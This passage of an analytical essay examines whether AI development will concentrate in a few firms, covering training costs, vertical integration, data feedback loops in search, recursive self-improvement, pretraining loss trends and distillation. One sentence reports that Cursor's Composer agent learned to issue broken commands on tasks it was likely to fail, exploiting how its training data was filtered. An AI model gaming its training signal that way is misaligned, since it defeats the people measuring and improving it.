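Spending on training compute has roughly tripled each year, according to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. At that pace, the $5 billion run in the example would cost about $48 billion two years later, and demand would have to grow from one billion units to 9.5 billion to keep a single firm's average cost at $6. They conclude that a market of a given size will support fewer developers over time, but that the market is also growing and nobody knows whether it will grow faster than training costs. If Sutton is right, the two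 are linked, because developers who expect a larger market will spend more on training runs. The number of firms could then stay low however large the market becomes.

Korinek and Vipra assess whether the AI market will tip, leaving customers and profits with one or a few firms, by looking at what tipped the markets for digital platforms. Firms in those markets often lost heavily for years before a shake-out left one or two survivors. Economies of scale and scope are at least as strong in AI. Network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each user as others join, are much weaker, because a chatbot doesn't directly improve for one user when another signs up. User inertia helps firms that are already popular. Data feedback loops exist, but Korinek and Vipra do not think user data is the main source of improvement.

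A market can also narrow when developers and their suppliers combine, which economists call vertical integration. Most developers need chips, cloud services, data and a way to reach customers, and a company that owns one of these can refuse it to competitors or charge them more. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing its own models. Google trained its models on material from its own platforms, including YouTube, and built them into Gmail and its office software. Meanwhile, developers without such platforms were losing access to data from the web. One study found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software.

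Integration can also lower prices. If a chip designer, a cloud company and an AI developer each add a markup, the customer pays all three, whereas a single owner has reason to charge only one. Regulators therefore have to ask whether rivals can still buy the inputs on reasonable terms. This access is hard to police when companies combine without merging. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of competing was a major reason for this deal and two similar ones.

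### Control of knowledge and control of everything else

*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, argues that the market would probably stay concentrated even if methods and weights leaked. Leaks might weaken the case for natural monopoly, since a rival could avoid spending the $5 billion. The paper uses a framework that David Teece proposed in 1986 to explain who profits from an invention. The framework separates appropriability, the inventor's ability to keep the knowledge from imitators, from complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to turn the knowledge into something customers will buy.

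The evidence is mixed on how well AI developers can capture the gains from their innovations. Patents protect AI models poorly, and Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Much training know-how is hard to write down, which helps protect it, but model weights can leak. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Within a month, several groups had released models built on it. By the end of the year, 30% of the language models from start-ups and academic groups were derived from Llama. Closed models nonetheless continued to attract many customers.

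Insulin is a clearer precedent for the second half of the argument. Azoulay and colleagues note that the patents on synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, and Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution. In AI they identify six complementary assets:

- the hardware and software for training
- the capacity to serve a model to customers
- safety and governance procedures
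- benchmarks for measuring performance
- training data that is not public
- data network effects, where use of a model improves it

One prediction is that the market for general models will be highly concentrated, with most newcomers confined to building applications on top of those models. Safety rules could increase concentration, because large firms can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. A large company such as Meta could upset this prediction by publishing its weights for its own commercial reasons.

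Some of the six assets exclude newcomers more than others. Many benchmarks are public, and several companies already know how to serve a large model, as the number of hosts for Kimi K3 showed. The prediction therefore depends mainly on training compute, private data and feedback from users. Training compute is a much weaker barrier if a developer can rent enough chips on the open market.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) agrees that new business will grow in applications, but predicts a worse future for the makers of general models. It argues that several models of roughly equal performance now compete, and that value has moved to the products built on them. It infers this from the similarity of the models and gives no profit figures. Even if it is right about profits, there could still be only a few firms training frontier models, just as few firms make aircraft although the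 business has often been unprofitable.

### When data feedback loops tip a market

The strongest theoretical case that user data leads to monopoly comes from Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*. Two firms offer a free service, such as a search engine, and earn money in proportion to their users. They take turns investing in quality. Raising quality by x costs a firm

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

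where D is the firm's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to improve, and α measures how much user data helps. Suppose α is 0.5. A firm with three quarters of the users then pays 0.125x in the second term, and its competitor pays 0.375x for the same improvement. The larger firm improves more cheaply, attracts more users and widens its cost advantage.

Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that the range of starting quality gaps from which both firms keep customers shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With α and γ both at 0.5, it shrinks by at least a third every two rounds, so after twenty rounds less than 2% of the possible starting gaps still lead to a shared market. Once the market has tipped, investment drops because the loser knows that the winner could cheaply match any improvement, and the winner has no close rival to stay ahead of.

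Tipping depends on quality having no ceiling. In older theories of learning by doing, a firm's costs fall with experience until they reach a minimum. The leader gets there first, and the laggard catches up as long as it keeps selling. Prüfer and Schottmüller accept that the same would happen in their model if quality had an upper limit. They also find that forcing firms to share user data removes the cause of tipping, since competitors then face the same cost of improving.

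Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, let firms charge prices and let learning flatten. Customers get a basic value from each product plus a bonus that grows with the data its maker has collected, up to a limit. Each firm can sell below cost now in order to collect data and profit later. In the basic version all customers buy from the same firm, so the model is less about whether the market tips than about who wins it. The winner is the firm with the higher total of basic value and

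V = (1 − δ) · (f₀ + δf₁ + δ²f₂ + …)

where f₀, f₁ and so on are the bonuses it would offer in this period and later ones if it won every time, and δ is the weight on the next period relative to this one.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the incumbent already offers the maximum bonus, worth $10 per period, while an entrant starts with no data and improves in equal steps. If the entrant needs five periods to reach $10, its V is $7.37, so it wins the market if its product is otherwise better by $2.63. If it needs twenty periods, its V is $3.95 and its product must be better by $6.05. The time an entrant needs to reach the maximum bonus protects the incumbent much more than the size of the incumbent's stock of data does.

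The entrant can use its price to compensate customers for a worse product for a while. Hagiu and Wright show that if both products had to be free, customers would compare only what they get today, and the entrant's product in the example would need to be better by the full $10. This helps explain why Prüfer and Schottmüller, whose firms charge users nothing, find such a strong tendency towards monopoly. A free chatbot is closer to their case, whereas developers who sell access by the token can subsidize new customers.

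Whether data favors a few firms also depends on whose experience it improves. Traffic data from one driver makes Google Maps better for everyone, which is learning across users. A smart thermostat that learns its owner's habits helps only that owner, which is learning within a user. In Hagiu and Wright's model, learning within a user makes it harder for that customer to leave but gives new customers no reason to prefer the larger firm. Customers with different histories could therefore stay with different firms. A chatbot that remembers a person's projects is learning within a user, whereas training the next model on millions of conversations is learning across users.

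When a product does both, customers have to guess which firm others will choose. If they expect the incumbent to win, it can win even when the entrant would have created more value. Forced data sharing is a less certain remedy here than in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, because an entrant that expects to receive the data for free has less reason to offer customers low prices now. Outside their academic work, Hagiu and Wright have criticized executives who think customer data gives an unbeatable advantage. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* quotes them as saying that "this thinking is usually wrong".

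### When AI helps to build the next AI

A developer's lead could also grow because its best model helps its own researchers. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and warn that the leader could keep pulling further ahead, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly.

Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong this loop must be to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. The product of the three responses must exceed one. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each 2.7-fold increase in effective computing power has added about 6.5 points to the index, and a given percentage increase in research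 effort has produced about the same percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency. Each additional index point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point a model gains raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to be rising, in which case an average over more than a year would understate its latest value. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its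 research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

They do not model competing developers, but the same threshold also matters for competition between them. In a simple example, two developers have equal staff and chips and learn nothing from each other. Each one's algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate dA/dt = A^ε, where ε is the combined strength of the feedback, and A starts at 2 for the leader and 1 for the follower. After one unit of time, the leader's efficiency is about 1.6 times the follower's if ε is 0.5, still 2 times if ε is 1, and about 5.8 times if ε is 1.5.

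In all three cases the follower reaches each level of efficiency the same length of time after the leader. Feedback alone does not lengthen this delay, but it changes how far the leader advances during it. A four-month lag would be a small handicap with weak feedback but could be a very large one with strong feedback. Small differences in skill could therefore become large differences in power, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the possible consequences.

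The delay would grow if the leader used its revenue to buy more chips, which Korinek and Vipra treat as a separate feedback loop. The delay would shrink if the leader sold access to its best model, because the follower's researchers could use it too. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading firms' best tools and making those firms share research results, subject to safety concerns. Leaks of methods would also shorten the delay.

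Limited compute may keep AI systems from driving their own improvement. OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work outside final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If experiments are indispensable, a thousand automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and the advantage would go to whoever owns the most chips. Raman and colleagues assume diminishing returns to investment, which let followers catch up, so more firms reach the frontier. Other formal work is less help on this question. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), which models how much a developer should spend on training, assumes a monopoly and leaves out self-improvement.

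### Assumptions that decide the outcome

The theories disagree mostly because they start from different assumptions, and most of these are open to measurement.

| Assumption | Outcome it favours | Measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs grow faster than revenue | Concentration of frontier development | Cost of each new frontier model against yearly industry revenue |
| Customers will pay much more for the best model | Concentration, even in a large market (Sutton) | Prices and sales of the top model against those ranked just below it |
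| Customers see leading models as interchangeable | Low prices at first, then fewer developers | How many customers switch after a small price change |
| Developers keep distinct strengths | Several surviving developers | Differences in scores and usage by type of task over several years |
| Rivals match a new model within a few months | Diffusion of capability, and less money for training | The capability lag, and how far prices fall once a rival catches up |
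| Newcomers can rent enough chips on ordinary terms | Diffusion of the means to train and serve models | Rental prices, waiting times and exclusive contracts |
| More user data keeps improving the product for everyone | Concentration | Gain in quality from each doubling of user data |
| Learning from user data flattens early | Diffusion, since entrants catch up | The amount of data at which further gains become negligible |
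| Learning helps only the user who supplied the data | Several firms, each keeping its own customers | Whether a new user gets better answers because others used the product |
| Each gain in capability adds more than about 15% to research effort per index point, and the leader keeps its best model to itself | Concentration of capability | Controlled trials of researchers' productivity, and the time between internal use and release |

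## What experiments show about the value of more data

The data feedback loop works only if extra data improves the product and the improvement wins customers. If either effect is weak, a firm with more users gains little advantage over its competitors. Economists have measured both effects in online services, mostly in web search. For language models, nearly all the evidence is about whether extra data improves the product, and most of it concerns training on web text, not on records of how people use the models.

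### Longer histories and wider ranges at Amazon

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's weekly forecasts of how much of each product it would sell. A retailer's data can grow by following each product for more weeks (T) or by covering more products (N). Statistical theory suggests that forecast errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, so four times as many weeks should halve the part of the error that comes from short histories, and sixteen times as many should quarter it.

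Longer histories improved Amazon's sales forecasts, with diminishing returns, but data on more products mostly made no difference. After controlling for both factors, the researchers also found that forecasts improved over the years, which they attributed to better technology.

This gives an established retailer only a temporary advantage, because an entrant builds up a history by staying in business. The result rests on observed forecasts, not on an experiment that deleted records at random, so products that stay on sale for years may simply be easier to predict. Bajari was also Amazon's chief economist, and Amazon had an interest in evidence that size gives little advantage.

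### Rare queries and common ones

Search engines learn from clicks. If most people who type a query skip the first two results and click the third, that is evidence that the third should rank higher. Engines should therefore do worst on queries that few people have typed.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, found that rare queries accounted for the differences in quality between search engines and made up 74% of the traffic in the data. They then varied the amount of data available to Cliqz, a small privacy-oriented search engine with its own web index, while keeping its algorithm fixed. More data on rare queries improved its results, which were rated by human assessors.

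Only the data changed, so the experiment is good evidence that data caused the improvement. It may understate the effect, since an engineer with more data would also redesign the algorithm to use it. But assessors judge only whether results are relevant, so the experiment doesn't test whether better results would lead anyone to switch search engines. Klein and colleagues conclude that making large engines share data is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient.

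Schaefer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in Learning from Data*, found in Yahoo's search logs that results improved as more people searched for the same thing, and improved faster when the engine had longer histories of the individual searchers. In Hagiu and Wright's theory, this combination of learning across users and learning within a user can let an incumbent win even against a better entrant. The gain in Yahoo's results was modest, however. The share of searches that led to a click rose by three to five percentage points between a query's first search and its five-thousandth.

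### Paying people to use Bing

The most complete test of the loop, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), covers both links. It combines a field experiment on users with an analysis of search logs from Microsoft's Bing.

For the logs, they followed queries that Bing had never seen before and recorded how the click-through rate, the share of searches that led to a click, changed as Bing served each query more often. Comparing early searches with later ones would mislead, because the click-through rate for a typical query drifts downwards over time for other reasons. The researchers therefore counted only the changes that followed when Bing replaced its top result. They fitted the curve

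CTR(q) = α + β · (q^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

where q is the number of earlier searches for the query, β (0.0056) measures the value of data and θ (0.946) measures how fast returns diminish. With θ so close to one the curve is nearly logarithmic, so each doubling of searches adds a roughly constant amount. From the first search to the five-thousandth, the gain is 6.1 points, or about half a point per doubling. If Bing had Google's click data, which is several times larger than its own, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

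To measure how people respond to search engine quality, Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 desktop users through the survey panel Prolific. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The researchers asked one group to choose a search engine, and only 1.2% of its Google users chose Bing. They offered most of another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users in that group, 58% accepted, and a third of those who switched kept using Bing once they were no longer paid and could choose freely.

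The extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people who were paid to use Bing. They noticed and rated Bing lower, but its market share in this group fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true drop could be zero or as large as nine points.

Allcott and colleagues estimate in a simulation that giving Google's data to Bing would leave Google's share of the US desktop market unchanged at 88.9% and benefit the average user by one cent a year. Even if every user were attentive and knew exactly how good both engines were, sharing the data would lower Google's share by less than half a percentage point. Making users attentive and informed, without sharing any data, would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Feedback from data amplified the effects of the other policies they simulated by only about 1%.

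The researchers reasonably call the part about data more speculative than the rest. It uses only new queries, few of which ever become popular, and it covers clicks but not the web index that a search engine also needs. The participants were richer and better educated than Americans in general, and the study did not cover phones. The researchers have interests on both sides, since three have worked at Microsoft Research, another has consulted for Google in litigation, and Bing supplied the logs.

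Klein and colleagues seem more optimistic about sharing data, but they studied a much smaller engine. At half a point per doubling of data, an engine with a thousandth of Google's data would gain about five points from receiving all of it, compared with 1.3 points for Bing. A shortage of data is therefore a much higher barrier for a start-up than for the second-largest firm. The two studies do conflict over common queries. A logarithmic curve never levels off, so the larger engine should stay ahead on every query, but Klein and colleagues found hardly any difference on common ones. Learning probably levels off for queries that millions of people type, and Allcott and colleagues would not have seen this because they sampled new queries.

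### The order against Google

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how users interact with results, but not its advertising data, and he barred exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine. The final terms followed in December 2025. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing until the appeal is over. The Justice Department and most of the states in the case appealed in February.

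If Allcott and colleagues are right, the shared click data will do little for Bing, and the restrictions on contracts will matter more to the extent that they lead people to try another engine. They did not study sharing the index, and Judge Mehta had AI companies in mind as well as search engines. A chatbot developer that needs fresh web results has no index, so it could gain more than Bing.

### What a doubling of text buys

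Researchers can measure the first link more precisely in language models. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how these predictions are scored, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "chocolate" after the first three words. A probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The average over many tokens is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

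Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the amount of data, as long as the model is large enough to absorb it:

L ∝ D^(−0.095)

Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.095), or about 0.936, so a loss of 2.00 would drop to about 1.87. Halving the loss would take about 1,500 times as much data.

Developers at first responded mainly by building larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that these were starved of text. For a fixed amount of compute, a developer should increase the model and the data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many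 parameters, about a fifth of the text and a similar compute budget. They fitted

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the part of text that no model can predict. For Chinchilla the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Doubling the text alone cuts the third term to 0.13 and the whole loss by 1.5%, and ten times the text cuts it by 4%. When Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024, the gain from a doubling came out below 1%.

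Developers no longer use these curves as recipes, because they now train on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule suggests, to get small models that are cheap to run. But the curves still describe how returns diminish. A developer with twice as much text of the same kind as its rival gets a slightly better model, and needs more chips to train on the extra text.

### Whether the text is running out

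Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in the 2024 version of *Will We Run Out of Data?* that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Their 2022 version had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They moved the date because filtered web pages work about as well for training as carefully chosen books and articles, and because models can train on the same text several times without much harm.

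Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, mention in passing that frontier models read hundreds of trillions of tokens, which would already put them near the middle of that range. Running out of public text does not by itself favour the leader, because every developer runs out of the same text. It does raise the value of text that others can't get, such as private archives and customers' conversations.

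Selecting text more carefully also makes the supply go further. Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of the publicly known training methods and the best public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different text. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

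All the text in this experiment was public, so the twelvefold gain did not depend on having users. Anyone with the same web pages and a good filter could have achieved it, which favours diffusion. But closed developers keep their filters secret, which works against diffusion. The models were also tiny. The largest training runs used 10^19 operations, which under the Chinchilla rule suits a model with about 300 million parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K3 has. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text and distinguish it from better text.

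Developers can also generate training text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI had a model rewrite web pages to make them clearer and more useful. Training on the rewritten pages reached a given score up to 7.7 times as fast as training on ordinary web text. The facts still come from people, however, and DatologyAI sells data preparation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data and leave open how far it can extend a collection of text. If it works at scale, developers could use computing power to make more data, and a shortage of text would then give the best-funded developers another advantage.

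### Faster gains in pretraining

Until November 2026, outsiders had little idea whether the largest developers were reaching the limits of text. Then *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki published the figures as a basis for shared safety limits, and acknowledged that they also help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

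Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for the evaluation group METR. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens the model is choosing between) is now falling by about 14% a year instead of 2%. The standard scaling laws predict a slowdown.

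These figures show no sign that the developer has run out of useful text, but they don't show what caused the acceleration. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that and the size of each training set, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from more text, better text, more chips or better methods. Raschka mentions one mundane possibility, the share of code in the training mix. A larger share would lower the loss on a code test without improving the model equally at everything else.

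gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and the 2026 models combine the fixes with two years of accumulated research and a stock of chips it had not been able to use well. On that account the speed is a one-off recovery. The data fit this quite well. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes, the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. He also lists reasons for caution, including a small test set and a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which alters what the average measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, then published a falling loss curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He is the Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws.

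Kaplan also points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which uses tasks with checkable answers and the model's own attempts at them. A developer needs chips and well-designed tasks for this, but not customers.

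### Does usage data give developers an edge?

AI developers act as if users' conversations are valuable training data. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default. It then began asking them for permission to do so. This shows that the company expected the data to help, but not how much its models improved.

The code editor Cursor has published results that come closer to measuring the value of user data. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Cursor, 2025) describes releasing a new version to users, recording which suggestions they accept, training on that record and releasing again, with about two hours between steps. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them 28% more often. In March 2026 the company reported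 smaller gains from a similar method on its coding agent, Composer. About 2% more of the agent's edits survived in users' code. The agent also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples with broken commands, so they carried no penalty.

So usage data can improve an AI product quickly. Its effect on concentration depends largely on how the improvement changes with the number of users, which Cursor does not report. If four million requests a day would have produced the same improvement as 400 million, an entrant could catch up within weeks. Only Cursor can test this, by training the same model on random fractions of its records, as Klein and colleagues did with Cliqz.

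In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation, or training on its models' outputs. All three are independent companies. Anthropic did not name the laboratories inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi, and some industry observers infer that a developer with a parent company's user data has less need to learn from a rival's model.

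I would not put much weight on the inference. It compares three accused companies with a few others that Anthropic did not accuse, which doesn't show that the others abstained from distillation. The independents also have users. DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store in January 2025. User data is also a poor substitute for distillation, which mainly supplies worked reasoning. Shopping records, videos and phone logs contain very little of that, and even a chat log mostly records what people asked and whether they seemed satisfied, not correct solutions. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the largest collections of chats, and they still pay experts to write solutions.

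A weaker version of the claim is plausible. A developer inside a large company can afford to buy or make the data it lacks, and it has video and other material that helps with particular products. These advantages come more from money and scope than from a feedback loop. A good test would be which developers fall behind, and on which tasks, if closed developers succeed in cutting off access to their outputs.

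### From search engines to agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps instead of returning a page of links, may learn from use very differently from search engines. The search studies are still the best evidence on the whole loop, in which use generates data, data improves the product, and a better product attracts more use. Some of their findings should carry over to agents. More records of the same kind bring diminishing returns, extra data helps most with rare cases, and people who have never tried a competitor won't notice that it has improved.

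Demand could respond much more strongly to quality for AI agents than for search. Reversing the order of Bing's results drove away few users, partly because a person can scroll down the page and find the right link anyway. When an agent files the wrong tax form, the customer has to redo the work. A company that buys thousands of hours of agent work can compare success rates and switch providers based on them, so an improvement too small to matter in search might shift a lot of revenue.

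Each record from an agent may also be worth more than a record from a search engine. A click is a weak sign that a result was useful, whereas an agent's history can show that the tests passed, the customer kept the edit or the payment went through. But agent developers have several substitutes for customer data, unlike search engines, which have no good substitute for clicks. Developers can hire experts, and they can build simulated offices and software projects where the model can practise. These methods take money and chips, but not a large customer base. Developers also can't use many of the most valuable records, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on their business customers' data by default.

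The largest unknown is how far learning transfers from one task or customer to another. Allcott and colleagues measured what Bing learns about a query from earlier searches for that query, and their results changed little when they allowed for learning from other queries. Language models generalize much more widely. If fixing one company's accounts makes an agent better at fixing another's, the largest developer could gain in the way Prüfer and Schottmüller's model of tipping assumes. If the agent instead learns mostly about one company's files and habits, the learning is within-user, and a large customer base helps much less.

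## How much capability can be copied from a model's outputs

A developer with few users and no budget for expert-written solutions can still train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. How well this works affects how long a leading developer can stay ahead.

### From prompts to a trained student

The word has two meanings, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of an online textbook, covers both. In the technical version, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to the possible next tokens. Suppose that after "I really like" the teacher gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, "music" 0.3 and "swimming" 0.2. If q stands for the student's probabilities, training minimizes

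−0.5 ln q(chocolate) − 0.3 ln q(music) − 0.2 ln q(swimming)

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

In everyday distillation, the student sees only the text the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "chocolate", training minimizes −ln q(chocolate), and the example doesn't show how likely the teacher was to write "music". The student would need about a hundred continuations of the same text to learn that "music" turns up 30% of the time, give or take five percentage points. Companies that sell access to closed models don't return the full probabilities, so anyone distilling a competitor's model has to work from the text alone.

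A developer that wants its model to reason better about chemistry starts by collecting prompts, usually around a million according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today*. Lambert thinks finding good ones is often the hardest part. The developer sends the prompts to the teacher model and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. Reasoning adds a lot of text. Stanford's Alpaca dataset, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or 190 per prompt, whereas OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

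The developer then filters the teacher's answers. Where a program can check the result, the developer can ask for several answers and keep the correct ones. The student trains on the remaining answers by predicting each next token, as in pretraining. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The student picks up the teacher's phrasing along with its methods, and Lambert gives this as the reason some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.

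Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts comes next. The teacher's answers help little at this stage, because the student has to learn from its own output. This part of training can be long. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes the recipe for GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model from February 2026, as one supervised stage followed by three reinforcement learning stages, for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour.

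Developers also combine the two. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token. This needs the teacher's probabilities, so it works best when the developer holds the teacher's weights. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes ordinary distillation, on-policy distillation and self-distillation as standard parts of this year's frontier recipes. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs. Most distillation in the industry therefore doesn't involve a competitor's model.

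Distillation differs from the other ways of catching up in what the copier still has to supply.

| What the copier takes | What the copier still needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The weights file | Chips to run it | The same model, immediately |
| The model's outputs | A base model, good prompts, filtering, reinforcement learning and the chips for all of it | A different model with some of the teacher's abilities |
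| Published or leaked methods | Data, staff, chips and a full training run | A new model that has learned nothing from the original |

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) objects to the common description of distillation as model theft, because the distiller sees only the replies that any customer could get, never the weights or the source code.

### What DeepSeek's experiments found

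The best-known results come from DeepSeek, which released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It also trained several smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME (a mathematics competition for American high-school students), MATH (a collection of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

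| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the largest student came within ten points of its teacher with about a twentieth of the weights. Even the smallest student did well on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, but it scored only nine points above guessing on GPQA, which offers four choices per question. Small students apparently learn how to work through problems much more easily than they learn science.

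DeepSeek trained the student models on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. That much text would cost $60,000 at the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charged for Kimi K3's output in July 2026. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on R1's written outputs, so the result is relevant to what a competitor could do with written answers alone. That description conflicts with Epoch AI's statement that the students had access to R1's full probabilities, which would make the result a poor guide to that case.

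The same paper contains two experiments without a teacher. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained its large base model only by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with no worked examples of reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Beren cites this as proof that a developer doesn't need anyone else's reasoning to start, though he grants that the method was less efficient and that the model behaved a little oddly. When DeepSeek tried the same approach on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the version that learned from R1.

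A large model learned to reason without a teacher, while a small one gained much more from a teacher than from its own practice. The small-model comparison is close to controlled, since the base model was the same size and DeepSeek ran both versions. But it covers only one size and one teacher, and more reinforcement learning might have narrowed the difference. R1-Zero was also not wholly free of outside influence. DeepSeek told the journal *Nature*, which published the work in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by AI.

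Training on a stronger model's outputs doesn't always improve the student. *DistillGuard* (2026), a small test of defences against distillation, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The student's MATH score went from 68.4% to 67.8%, and its score on a coding test fell from 94.5% to 91.5%. The teacher was only somewhat stronger and shared the student's pretraining, so it had little to add. When the student was trained on the teacher's answers without the reasoning, its MATH score fell to 31.4%, 37 points below where it started. Each experiment used one graphics chip for about 15 hours and a single random seed, so the small changes mean little, but the 37-point drop is unlikely to be chance.

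### Several-fold savings and a ten-fold gap

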